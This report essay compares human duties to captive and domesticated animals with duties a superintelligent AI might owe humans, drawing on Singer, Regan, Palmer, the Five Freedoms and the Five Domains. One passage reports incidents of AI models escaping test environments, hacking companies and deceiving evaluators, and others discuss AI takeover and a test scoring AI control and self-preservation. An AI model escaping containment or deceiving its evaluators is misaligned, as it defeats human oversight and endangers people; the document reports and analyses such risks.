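# What Human Duties to Captive and Domesticated Animals Suggest About AI Duties to Humans

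## The comparison between keeping animals and caring for humans

The idea that machines might keep humans much as humans keep animals is more than half a century old. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and asked computer scientists where such machines might lead. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, replied that people who lost control to computers might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

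The danger Minsky described in the 20 November issue of Life (1970) was a computer that directs a country's economy or nuclear defences and comes to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, not a conquest by hostile robots. Nobody could just unplug it, because Minsky thought that switching off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. People would lose control of the computer because they had come to depend on it. Minsky's timetable was badly wrong. He expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and colleagues who thought him hasty commonly said fifteen. But his remark about pets concerns what would happen after such a machine arrived, so the missed date does little to settle whether he was right about that.

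Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports that the thought of intelligent machines in charge at first scared Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, but that he later told a technology conference in Austin it would turn out "really good for humans". He said it would take hundreds of years, and that by then the machines would be clever enough to know they had to preserve nature, including humans. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he said that people want to be "the family pet", looked after all the time, and that he had begun to feed his own dog steak and chicken every night on the principle of "do unto others". At about the same time, Elon Musk used the pet comparison as a warning. Snyder quotes him as saying that superintelligent robots would treat humans like "pet Labradors". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* recalls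 a magazine interview in which Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, had also imagined humans being to robots what dogs are to humans.

All four men had in mind machines well beyond human ability. A superintelligent AI is one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People in the industry now discuss it as a near prospect. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Others doubt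 that AI research will speed itself up so sharply. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* sets their evidence of diminishing returns against a guess by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI already causes perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that superintelligence remains hypothetical, with no agreed technical threshold for its arrival.

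In this comparison, a keeper is whoever controls where another being lives, what it gets and whether it may leave, and the cared-for species is the one living under that control. An AI would count as a keeper of humans only if it held that control itself. If a company or a government gave the AI its orders, the keeper would be a group of humans with a very powerful tool, and the history of tyranny would be a better guide than the history of zoos. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger and thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. Some writers also reverse the comparison, with humans as the keepers of AI systems whose own welfare might matter, but that is a separate question and is not considered below.

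Parents and guardians also hold power over dependants, but their dependants have protections that kept animals lack. A parent expects a child to grow up and become an equal, and an adult's guardian answers to courts and relatives of the ward's own species. A kept animal will never catch up with its keeper, and only other humans can hold the keeper to account. This report looks to animals first because humans under a superintelligent AI could find themselves in the same position.

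### Kinds of kept animal

Wozniak and the others all compared humans in the care of machines to pets, usually dogs. None compared them to hens kept for eggs. But pets are only one kind of kept animal, and the keeper's purpose determines much about an animal's life, including how long it lives and what happens when it stops being useful.

| Relation | What the keeper wants | What this purpose leaves exposed | A human counterpart |
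|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | Display, education, the survival of a species | The individual whom the population does not need | An AI that preserves a human population as part of nature |
| Farm | Meat, milk, eggs, wool or labour | Whatever does not affect output, and often life itself | An AI that needs something people produce |
| Laboratory | Knowledge, usually for the benefit of others | The animal's body, which an experiment may harm on purpose | An AI that experiments on people |
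| Companion | Company and affection | The animal whose owner loses interest | An AI that values having people about |
| Sanctuary | The animals' own good, with no sale, performance or breeding for use | Any wish to live somewhere else | An AI that looks after people for their own sake |

Real cases mix these purposes. A zoo may do research, and a farmer may be fond of a cow. The distinctions still matter because arguments for a comfortable human future tend to shift between them. Wozniak gave three reasons for his optimism: the machines would need humans, they would want to keep nature, and humans were "gods originally". An AI that needed humans would relate to them roughly as a farmer does to cattle, and its care would be secure for as long as the need lasted. An AI that kept humans as a part of nature would be closer to a zoo or a wildlife park, where the population comes first and an individual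 animal can be surplus. Respect for humans as its makers might lead an AI to run something like a sanctuary. None of these reasons would make humans like family pets, which are kept out of affection.

The comparison also depends on whether the animals are captive, domesticated or both. A captive animal is one that cannot leave. A domesticated animal belongs to a population that has changed over generations of breeding under human influence. A tiger in a zoo is captive but belongs to a wild species. A stray dog is domesticated even though it has no keeper. Taming changes only an individual, so a hand-reared tiger may become tame, but its cubs will be born no tamer than any others.

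The dog is about the most favourable example anyone could choose of an animal living comfortably in human care. Dogs descend from wolves through a very long line of animals that lived and bred around people, and they owe much of their ease in human homes to that ancestry. Their comfort is therefore little guide to how a wolf would fare there. Humans have no such ancestry with AI. They are used to houses, timetables and rulers, which may help, but they became used to them among other humans. The first people to live under a superintelligent keeper would therefore resemble captive wild animals more than pets, however gentle the keeper was, and the experience of zoos with wild species is more relevant to them than the experience of dog owners. Their distant descendants might be more like pets if the keeper also decided who had children.

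### Welfare and rights

People who object to the way someone keeps an animal may be complaining about its welfare or its rights. Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal, chiefly as the animal experiences it. Animal rights are claims that nobody may override merely because others would benefit.

Consider a chimpanzee that gets plenty of good food but lives in a small enclosure. To judge its welfare, we would also need to know whether it has company and something to climb, how it sleeps, and whether it paces or pulls out its hair. It may well be doing badly in these respects, and the good food would not excuse the keeper. But the keeper could fix these problems without releasing the chimpanzee, by enlarging the enclosure, bringing in other chimpanzees and hiding the food in puzzles. If this worked and the chimpanzee showed every sign of contentment from then on, no objection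 would remain on welfare grounds.

Someone who thinks the chimpanzee has a right to liberty will not be satisfied, because on that view a keeper who confines it to entertain visitors still wrongs it after the improvements. The two approaches can also differ in the opposite direction. A vet who shuts a chimpanzee in a small cage for a fortnight after surgery may make it miserable, and a welfare assessor has to record that misery in full. A defender of rights can readily accept the cage, since the confinement is for the chimpanzee's benefit. The approaches also differ over sacrificing one animal for others. If a painful experiment on this chimpanzee would spare a thousand others the same pain, a person who counts only welfare has a strong reason to go ahead, while a right of the kind just defined would block the experiment.

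Whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty remains an open question, and many people who care about chimpanzees deny that it does. Rights and welfare are also compatible ideas, since one could hold that every kept animal has a right to a decent level of welfare and to nothing more.

People judge captivity very differently when the captive is a human rather than a chimpanzee. If an adult were given excellent meals and a comfortable flat but locked inside, most onlookers would object without first asking how the person felt. Most people think about one another largely in terms of rights and about animals largely in terms of welfare. The best-known standards for kept animals reflect this difference. The Five Freedoms, a British list from 1979 of harms and deprivations from which kept animals should be free, deal mainly with welfare. An AI could therefore apply a respectable human standard for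 animal care to humans word for word and meet much of it while still keeping them confined.

### Prediction, standard and warning

People have used the comparison to predict how AI will behave, to say how it should behave, and to warn against an outcome. An argument that works for one of these purposes may not work for another.

Musk's Labradors and Wozniak's family pet are weak predictions, because people treat animals in so many different ways. The same household may eat a pig for dinner and let a dog sleep on the bed, so even an AI that copied human conduct exactly could treat people in almost any way. There is also no particular reason to expect an AI to copy human conduct, since people keep pets because they like company, and an AI may not. Evidence about AI systems themselves is more relevant, though it is hard to interpret. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do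 next*, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how well future AIs that far outnumber and outthink humans would treat them, and about how much it matters that present systems mostly seem "pretty nice". TVW mentions incidents that count against this niceness, in which models broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies, or tried to deceive the people evaluating them. No one knows how those incidents would scale to a superintelligent AI, but they are still better evidence than the way people treat their pets.

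The comparison serves as a warning when someone describes a kept animal's life as something to avoid. Although Wang is confident that superintelligence is coming, he wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI, TheWrap reports. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would deprive humans of their freedom. A warning needs less evidence than a prediction because the outcome only has to be possible and bad. But calling it bad presupposes some view about how a keeper ought to treat those in its power, and Wozniak calls much the same outcome good.

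The main concern here is the standard that view sets. Luck gives a practical reason to work it out before any superintelligent AI exists. People board aeroplanes although a crash would kill them, because the best case is a safe arrival and the odds are good. If the best case were a traumatic hijacking that lasted days but that everybody survived, people would refuse to board without needing to know the odds of a crash. Luck argues that, similarly, if the best humans can hope for from a superintelligent AI is the life of a pet, and that life would be bad, this is reason enough not to build the AI, whatever the risk of extinction, provided that the alternatives are not worse.

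Luck also distinguishes an aligned AI, whose goals all fit appropriately with human goals, from a merely friendly one, which is well disposed to humans but may have some goals that do not fit with theirs. A pet owner is friendly in this sense. She is fond of her dog, but she also goes on holiday, changes jobs and moves to a flat that does not allow dogs. Written standards for animal care are largely attempts to define what such a keeper still owes an animal when her other aims conflict with its care.

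Applying those standards to humans requires that the reasons behind them also apply to humans. If keepers owe a chimpanzee company and something to do because it can suffer from boredom and depends on them for relief, then an AI that kept humans would owe them at least as much, since humans can also suffer from boredom and would depend on the AI in the same way. This argument does not assume that an AI would imitate its makers. Nor does it assume that people have lived up to the standards, since a rule against leaving a social animal alone in a bare cage can be good even if most keepers break it.

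The words "at least" apply to the protections in the standards, not to the permissions. Many of the same codes and customs let an owner sell a dog, sterilise it, or have a vet kill it when treatment costs too much, and nobody who appeals to them on behalf of humans means to apply those permissions to humans. Unlike every other kept species, humans can also say what they want, dispute the keeper's reasons and make rules for themselves, so a keeper who gave them only what a good zoo gives a chimpanzee would be ignoring those abilities.

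## Why a keeper owes anything to the kept

Philosophers have offered three main reasons why people owe anything to the animals they keep. Animals can suffer, they have lives of their own that nobody may treat as a resource, and some of them depend on people because people made them dependent. These reasons imply different duties in cases such as a wild deer starving in a hard winter, a tiger born in a zoo, and a stray dog.

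### Sentience, rights and dependence

Sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things, is the basis for duties that covers the most animals. In *All Animals Are Equal*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (1986) argues that a being without it has no interests at all. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it will suffer, whereas a stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of who has them. A pig's pain therefore counts as much as a similar human pain, though the pig need not be treated identically, since it has no use for a vote, for example. Singer thinks that drawing the line at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour.

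On this view the deer's hunger matters as much as the dog's, which seems to oblige people to feed the deer if they can do so easily. According to the philosopher Clare Palmer's *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (2015), Singer resisted that conclusion because he thought people knew too little about ecology to interfere in the wild. Palmer doubts that ignorance is a sufficient reason, because some measures, such as vaccinating animals against a very painful disease, would almost certainly do more good than harm. A zoo that gave the tiger a good life would satisfy Singer's principle, and a zoo that made it miserable might also satisfy it if others benefited enough.

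Tom Regan, the best-known philosopher of animal rights, objected to this willingness to trade one individual's suffering against the benefit to others. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) says utilitarians treat the individual like a cup, valuing the sweetness of what is in it but not the cup itself. He imagines having his rich and cranky Aunt Bea killed for her money and giving a large share of it to a children's hospital. If nobody finds out and enough children benefit, a utilitarian has to approve.

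Regan (2004) argues instead that certain individuals have equal inherent value and that nobody may treat them as resources for others. He calls them "subjects-of-a-life", beings that perceive, want, remember and anticipate, and to whom it matters what happens to them. He draws a deliberately cautious line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, but allows that other animals may qualify. The deer, the tiger and the dog all qualify once they are grown, so on this view nobody may hunt the deer or put the tiger on show, however good its enclosure.

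But a right not to be used does not include a right to be fed. Palmer points out that Regan defended no right to food, medical care or rescue, so under his theory no one has a duty to feed the deer, even if they starve. The theory also gives little guidance on who should look after the tiger once the zoo has stopped exhibiting it.

Palmer fills this gap by looking at the history between people and the animal. Everyone has a duty not to harm a sentient animal by making it worse off than it would have been without them, but a duty to help it arises only from some earlier involvement. Parents owe their own child care that they don't owe other people's children, and Palmer argues that someone who breeds a dependent animal takes on a similar duty, especially if the dependence began with a capture from the wild. The zoo bred the tiger and built the fence that stops it hunting, so the zoo owes it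 food and treatment for as long as it lives. People may feed the deer, but they do no wrong by leaving it alone unless they helped cause its hunger, for instance by building on its winter grazing.

Stray dogs are a harder case. Palmer (2011), in *Animal Ethics in Context*, says that people owe medical care to the dogs they have bred and not to wild wolves. But a stray may be several generations away from any owner, and Palmer concedes that it may be unclear who has to help a diseased feral cat in the same position. If humanity as a whole has to help, then a woman who has never owned a dog shares a duty that she did nothing to create. If special duties instead bind only those who accept them, she is excused, but so is a breeder who never meant to look after the puppies.

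The philosopher Trevor Hedberg, in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*, accepts that relationships strengthen the duty to help but denies that the duty depends on them. Palmer argues that we must rescue a drowning child we have never met because trade, politics and communication now connect all humans. Hedberg replies that a drowning child had the same claim centuries ago, before this global community existed. He concludes that even a wild animal has a weak claim to help when its need is great and helping requires little sacrifice, and that the claim grows stronger with the relationship. This seems the better view. If he is right, even an AI that had done nothing to cause a famine would owe the hungry whatever help it could easily give.

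### The same grounds applied to humans

Humans are sentient no matter who keeps them, and they are subjects of a life on any reading of Regan. Neither ground depends on where the AI came from or how it gained control. But each has the same weakness for humans as for animals. If an AI managed the affairs of billions of people and only added up their satisfactions, it would encounter many cases like Regan's Aunt Bea, in which killing one person increases the total. And as long as it used nobody, an AI could do nothing during a famine it had not caused without violating any of the rights that Regan defended.

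The dependence ground is different because it applies only if the AI, or the people who deployed it, took away humans' means of providing for themselves. Suppose a superintelligent AI existed but people kept their farms, workshops and skills. They would be in the deer's position, and on Palmer's account the AI would have to avoid harming them but would not have to support them. Suppose instead that companies used AI to take over food production and nearly all paid work, until most people could no longer grow, make or earn what they needed. Those people would be in the tiger's position. The companies would owe them support, and so would the AI if it had taken control for itself.

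Some people would have handed over the work voluntarily, whereas the tiger never agreed to anything. But a farmer who automates because every competitor has done so has little choice, and her grandchildren, who never learned to farm, have none. After a few generations, the companies that began the process might no longer exist, and then, as with the stray dog, nobody would be clearly responsible for the many people in need. It would be safer to settle who owes what before people become dependent.

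Unlike animals, humans would have made their keepers, and Wozniak hoped that an AI would respect humans for this reason. Palmer's comparison with parents offers little support for this hope. Parents acquire a duty by creating a dependent child, but it does not follow that the child owes them anything in return. Van Belle (2026) suggests in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* that care for parents evolved in societies where the old passed on knowledge, and that humanity probably could not claim moral privilege as the AI's designer. Grown children often feel that they owe their parents something, but usually for years of care rather than for having been born.

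The fact that humans made the AI matters more because of what they could do before it existed. Tigers never had a say in what zookeepers would care about, or in whether there would be zookeepers at all, but some humans will have had that say about AI, and this makes them responsible to the rest. Developers who knowingly built a system that would leave everyone else dependent would owe those people roughly what a zoo owes its tiger, even if the AI now made the decisions. They also could not tell the others that "we" made it, because most people will have had no part in building it.

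### The consistency argument

All of this assumes that humans are entitled to appeal to such duties, and their own conduct towards animals may count against them. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an advocacy group's article, quotes Sam Tucker of the organisation Open Paws, who says that people often justify their use of animals by their own greater intelligence. If we train an AI to think in the same way, he expects it to treat us "probably not very well". That is a prediction, but the same thought can support a moral conclusion:

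1. Humans justify using animals by saying that animals are less intelligent.
2. This justification works only if greater intelligence entitles a being to use less intelligent ones.
3. A superintelligent AI would be more intelligent than humans.
4. The AI would therefore be entitled to use humans.
5. Nobody can object when others act on a principle that they rely on themselves.
6. So humans could not object.

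The first premise is true of some people, but others appeal to custom or to the need for food, and some do not use animals at all. The third is true by definition. The fifth is weaker than it looks. A thief who has his own wallet stolen may get little sympathy, but whoever took it has still done wrong, and anyone else can say so. At most, then, the argument would embarrass the humans who hold the principle, without making the AI's conduct right.

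The second premise matters most, and there are two ways to reject it. One is to say that the justification was always bad. Singer observes that greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, and asks why it should entitle humans to use other animals. Regan grants that human life can have a richness that other animals' lives lack, but denies that this gives humans any basis for exploiting them. Anyone who holds this view can object to an AI that uses humans, but must also object to most farming.

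The other reply is that personhood, rather than intelligence, protects humans. Answering a question about zoos and superior aliens, the philosopher Allen Stairs (2008) follows Kant in treating as a person any being that can reflect on right and wrong and act accordingly. This moral category is separate from legal personhood, which a company can also have. On this view, persons must never be used merely as means. The capacity is a threshold, so how far a being exceeds it makes no difference. A woman who is better than her neighbours at sorting out hard moral cases does not gain the right to use them, and Stairs says the same of "an extraterrestrial with a four-digit IQ". The threshold rules out using people merely as means, but it does not settle whether a more competent being could be entitled to govern them.

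The threshold reply lets people protect themselves without giving up meat, which may be part of its appeal, but some humans do not meet the threshold. Infants cannot reflect on right and wrong, and neither can some people with severe brain damage. Singer notes that appealing to the capacity an infant will develop does not help a person whose brain damage is irreversible. An AI that relied on personhood alone would owe respect to most adults and might owe nothing directly to a baby. Neither reply provides a principle that covers every human and no other animal, and *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) holds that attempts to construct one fail.

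A superintelligent AI might also ask why the threshold for personhood should sit exactly where humans clear it, and could choose instead some capacity that only it had. The best answer is probably that moral reflection is not just one more ability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, some theories give animals a lesser status because they cannot respect another agent's rights or reciprocate. That reason would not apply to humans, however much cleverer the AI was, because they could respect its rights, if it had any, and keep agreements with it.

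Tucker's prediction needs separate evidence. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the image recognition systems, language models and recommender systems of the time had absorbed human prejudices about animals from their training data. But most of their examples contrast farmed animals with pets, so they do not show that an AI would rank humans below itself. Van Belle suggests, more hopefully, that an AI expecting a more capable successor would treat humans well in the hope that its successor would treat it the same way. He says he has high confidence in this principle, but also that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles on his list.

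### The Shepherd Test

Three researchers at IBM have tried to build a formal test out of the way humans treat animals. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose to judge whether an AI is superintelligent by how it behaves towards weaker agents. They call this the Shepherd Test, after the shepherd who tends a flock, guards it and sometimes culls it. The AI receives four scores between 0 and 1, which together make up its "behaviour vector":

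- I, instrumentalisation: how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- C, control: how far it controls what they do
- K, care: how much it does for them without direct benefit to itself
- P, self-preservation: how much priority it gives to its own survival

To pass, the AI must reach a threshold on every score. The thresholds for I, C and P are far above 0.5. Bouneffouf and colleagues set the threshold for K between two limits, α and β, and describe this as "bounded care". They don't assign a value to either limit.

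As an example with invented numbers, suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for use, control and self-preservation, and 0.3 for care. An AI that farms humans efficiently and looks after them tolerably well might score 0.9 on the first three and 0.4 on care, so it passes. An AI that lets people run their own affairs and helps them generously when they ask might score 0.1 for use, 0.1 for control, 0.5 for self-preservation and 0.9 for care, so it fails on everything except care.

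Yet Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passes would see the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans, by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy, and would avoid doing so. It is hard to see how an AI could avoid this and still score far above 0.5 for using and controlling them. Their table comparing the test with Turing's defines success as "alignment with human-animal dynamics", which fits the formula but contradicts their claim about domestication. They list ethical justification as a core component of the test, but the vector has no score for it. Adding one might not help much, because any coherent justification, including a factory farmer's, would be enough in their worked example, which puts a household robot in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner, a toy robot and a simulated pet.

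Passing the test may be meant as a warning. Bouneffouf and colleagues call the threshold potentially dangerous, and a test that detected an AI beginning to treat others as livestock would be useful. But they also present the test as a way to keep AI accountable to human interests, and they suggest a "Shepherd-compliant certification", which would make no sense if passing were a danger sign. They may instead have in mind an AI that dominates simpler machines and spares humans. Humans would then need a separate criterion, which the paper does not give, that sets maximum levels of use and control rather than minimum ones.

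The problem is treating a description of what people do as a standard. The formula is quite a fair summary of farming, in which people use and control animals a great deal and care for them up to a point, but it does not follow that any keeper ought to behave that way. Turning the same four scores into a standard would require deciding which values are acceptable, and that depends on a view about what the keeper owes. Regan would allow no use of humans as mere resources, however good the care. Singer would allow an AI to use a human only where the AI would accept the same use of any other being with similar interests. For Palmer, the care required would depend on whether the AI, or whoever deployed it, had left people unable to look after themselves.

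## The Five Freedoms and Five Domains applied to humans

Since the 1960s, scientists, vets and officials have been writing down what keepers owe their animals. The best-known results are the Five Freedoms, which grew out of British farming, and the Five Domains, which grew out of animal experiments in New Zealand. Both are attempts to work out how to keep animals decently, on the assumption that people will go on keeping them.

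### From five movements to five freedoms

In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described to British readers how intensive farms kept their animals, and the government responded by appointing a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell. People remember the committee's 1965 Brambell Report mostly for its modest demand that an animal be able to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs, all of which a person could do in a prison cell.

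The committee's idea of welfare was broader than this. According to *Brighton v RSPCA NSW*, an article on animal protection law, its report described welfare as "both the physical and mental well-being of the animal". Farmers often argued that a hen that kept laying, or a calf that kept growing, could not be suffering. In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, Brambell (1967) answered that active people who are forced to rest also gain weight, and would hardly take it as a sign of contentment. He also objected to requiring scientific proof of suffering before changing a farm, since parents whose child is suffering act on their own judgement without waiting for a measurement.

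Brambell's committee also held that whoever keeps a creature "wholly and continuously under control" must accept total responsibility for it. This is close to Palmer's argument from dependence. Brambell's point about weight also applies to humans, since an AI could not show that people were doing well merely by pointing to how long they lived or how much they produced.

The government appointed the Farm Animal Welfare Council as a standing adviser in July 1979 (Hansard, 1979), and the council issued its first version of the Five Freedoms that December. The version in common use appears in the council's *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993), which lists freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition; freedom from discomfort; freedom from pain, injury or disease; freedom to express normal behaviour; and freedom from fear and distress. Each freedom comes with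 a provision for securing it. For example, freedom from discomfort requires shelter and a comfortable place to rest.

The council called the freedoms "ideal states rather than standards for acceptable welfare", and expected farmers to pursue them within the "proper constraints of an efficient livestock industry". The needs of the farmer's business therefore limit the care an animal gets. Nobody has settled what the proper constraints on an AI's care for humans would be, and an AI with large projects of its own might limit that care quite tightly.

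In practice, farmers can come near the ideal without giving their animals very much. In July 1994, during McDonald's libel action against two London campaigners, a questioner read out a similar list, which required only "most normal patterns of behaviour", and asked whether one chicken producer's sheds met it. According to the transcript in McSpotlight's *Day 019* (1994), the witness replied that they were "just managing to achieve in a general sense these goals", although one could criticise the space and the lack of variety.

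### Why removing harms is not enough

A keeper cannot free an animal from hunger altogether, because a meal removes hunger for only a few hours, and an animal that never felt hungry would probably starve. In *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* (2016), the New Zealand animal welfare scientist David Mellor points out that hunger makes animals look for food, thirst makes them drink, and pain makes them pull away from whatever is injuring them. Keepers should therefore keep such feelings tolerable but strong enough to prompt the animal to do what it needs to do. The people who drew up the Five Freedoms understood this, and meant "as free as possible from". But others reprinted the Freedoms hundreds of times, mostly without that qualification, and Mellor says that some campaigners came to treat them as rights.

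He puts fear in a different group, along with loneliness and boredom, because it depends on how an animal sees its surroundings, and better surroundings can often relieve it. Even so, he does not expect any animal to escape fear entirely. That would not be desirable either, because a deer that felt no fear would not run from wolves.

An absolute reading of the Five Freedoms would be even worse for humans, because they sometimes choose to be hungry or frightened. An AI that followed it would have to treat a Muslim's Ramadan fast and a climber's fear on a rock face as failures of care. It might also treat force-feeding a hunger striker as a duty.

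Mellor's second objection matters more for the human case. Even if a keeper deals with every harm on the list, the animal only reaches a neutral state. Drinking after a long thirst may be pleasant, but the relief soon passes, and then the animal is just not thirsty. Someone stuck for a month in an airport hotel is in much the same state. She is fed, warm and safe, with a doctor on call, but she would not call it a good month. For animals, Mellor proposes adding things they enjoy, such as exploring, foraging, playing and looking after their young.

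He also thinks the list of harms is too short. The Five Freedoms cover six unpleasant feelings, while he counts eighteen that matter for mammals and birds, including breathlessness, nausea, frustration and helplessness. A human list would need to add others, such as humiliation and the sense of having been treated unfairly.

John Webster, the British veterinary scientist who gave the Freedoms their familiar form, replied in *Animal Welfare* (2016). He conceded that they leave out positive experience, but thought their great strength was that they describe outcomes. This is an advantage because animals can go without what has been provided for them. If a farmer puts out enough feed for twenty pigs and the strongest five eat most of it, the other fifteen are still hungry. Similarly, a government that judged an AI only by the hospital beds it provided would not know how the patients were doing.

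### A life worth living and a good life

Some years before this exchange, the Farm Animal Welfare Council had itself recommended, in *Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009), that policy do more than prevent cruelty and unnecessary suffering. In place of a list, it proposed a scale with three levels: a life not worth living, a life worth living, and a good life. Its chairman said that every animal should have a life worth living from the animal's own point of view, according to The Cattle Site's *FAWC Publishes Landmark Report on Welfare* (2009). A good life required welfare "substantially higher than any legal minimum", in the council's words as quoted by Schaffer and Ray (2015). UFAW's *Recent Reports and Comments* says the council wanted every farm animal to have at least a life worth living and a growing number to have a good life.

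An animal's place on the scale depends on the balance between its good and bad experiences. Nobody has worked out very precisely how to weigh these against each other, and Wemelsfelder (2022) still calls the idea of a good life scientifically under-developed.

The scale does not explicitly value length of life, which is a more serious gap when the animals are human. Most farm animals are killed young. In a later report on education, the council (FAWC) acknowledged that its definition of welfare puts no explicit moral value on how long an animal lives. It noted that people disagree about this, and gave the usual argument that length matters little because farm animals can imagine the future far less than humans can, and so lose little if their death is humane.

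Even if this argument holds for cattle, it fails for people on its own terms. An AI could give everyone an excellent life and then kill them painlessly in their sleep at sixty, without anyone suspecting it beforehand. Their experiences until then could be as good as if they were going to live longer, so on this scale each of them would have had a good life. Because humans plan decades ahead, a human version of the scale would have to count the years they lost.

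### How the Five Domains work

Mellor and C. S. W. Reid devised the Five Domains in 1994 to assess how much an experiment would harm the animals in it. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier assessments had concentrated on the procedure itself and largely ignored the rest of the animal's circumstances. For example, an injection might hurt a rat for a second, but waiting alone in a cage might make it miserable for months. Since 1997, New Zealand has required the committees that approve animal experiments to use the method, and people now also apply it to farms, zoos, pets and wildlife.

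An assessor first examines four domains: nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions. The last covers what the animal tries to do with its surroundings, with other animals and, since the 2020 version, with people. The assessor then infers from this evidence what the animal probably feels, which is the fifth domain, mental state. Mental state comes last because nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly. This order also stops an assessor from assuming that an animal is happy because its enclosure looks pleasant.

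Mellor and colleagues mention stabled horses that live on concentrated feed. These horses get all the nutrients they need, so there may be little to report under nutrition. But horses have a strong drive to graze for much of the day, and stabled horses on this diet can't. If they also chew at their stable doors, an assessor can reasonably infer frustration and record it under behavioural interactions. Assessors record each feeling under only one heading, even if it has causes in several, to avoid counting it twice.

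The assessor then grades harms and benefits separately. Harms run from A (none) through B (low and tolerable) to E (very severe), depending on their intensity and duration. Benefits run from 0 through + and ++ to +++. The horse might get a C for its frustration and a ++ for the company of another horse in the next stall, but the ++ would not cancel the C. A chance to do something enjoyable counts only if the animal takes it, so a paddock that the horse never enters would not improve its grade.

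The model's designers used letters and plus signs for the grades because they thought numbers would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve. They also see no way to combine the grades into a single score for quality of life, since nobody knows how much companionship makes up for a given amount of frustration. This is a problem for the 2009 scale, because placing an animal on it requires an overall judgement of this kind. Rating a life as "a good life" can therefore be at best an informed judgement based on separate grades.

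The earliest version of the Five Domains dealt only with harms, and its fifth domain listed thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear, pain and a catch-all "distress". In 2015, Mellor and Beausoleil added positive experiences and the idea of agency, an animal's capacity to act on its surroundings for its own ends. Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor (2026) take this further in the most recent revision, *Updating the Five Provisions*. They rename one of the things a keeper should provide from "Appropriate Behaviour" to "Appropriate Choices", partly because of experiments on choice and control. They add that the options must lead to different results that matter to the animal, and must be neither trivial nor impossibly hard. They report that Webster has made a similar change, turning his own freedom to behave naturally into "freedom of choice".

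### The standards read literally

The third column of the table below shows what a literal-minded AI might produce if it applied both standards to people. The last column gives something important that the AI could leave out while still complying with the standards.

| Standard | Provision for animals | Literal human version | What the human version omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition | Fresh water and a diet for full health and vigour | Safe water and an adequate diet for everyone | The choice to fast, or to eat badly |
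| Freedom from discomfort | Shelter and a comfortable resting area | A warm, dry home with a good bed | A door that the keeper may not open |
| Freedom from pain, injury or disease | Prevention, or rapid diagnosis and treatment | Prompt and excellent medical care | Consent to treatment |
| Freedom to express normal behaviour | Space, proper facilities and company of its own kind | Parks, workshops and other people | The chance to change what counts as normal |
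| Freedom from fear and distress | Conditions and treatment that avoid mental suffering | Safe streets and a soothing manner | Bad news that people need to hear |
| Nutrition | Food of good quality and variety | Varied meals that people enjoy | A say in what the land is used for |
| Physical environment | Suitable space, air, temperature, light and noise | Pleasant buildings and quiet nights | A say in what gets built or demolished |
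| Health | Treatment, and enough exercise for fitness | Medicine and sport | The right to take a risk for a good reason |
| Behavioural interactions | Chances to explore, socialise and deal calmly with people | Interesting work, friends and a courteous AI | Power over the rules that everyone lives by |
| Mental state | An inference from the other four | An estimate of each person's mood | The person's own verdict, and the reasons for it |

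Most of these gaps are easy to explain. Cows cannot give or refuse informed consent to an operation, for example, so people writing welfare standards for cows had no reason to mention consent. Drafters could fill several of the gaps by borrowing from medical ethics or housing law.

Normal behaviour is harder to apply, because someone must first decide what is normal for the species. Brambell advised studying the wild ancestors of farm animals, since farm animals keep many of their ancestors' habits even after thousands of years of domestication. The alternative is to look at what animals do where they are now, but then any shed would meet the standard, because normal behaviour would be whatever the shed allows. In a later hearing of the McDonald's case, someone asked a witness what was normal for a chicken that had never seen a hen and had grown up in a shed. The answer, in McSpotlight's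 *Day 089* (1995), began with eating, drinking and running around on deep litter.

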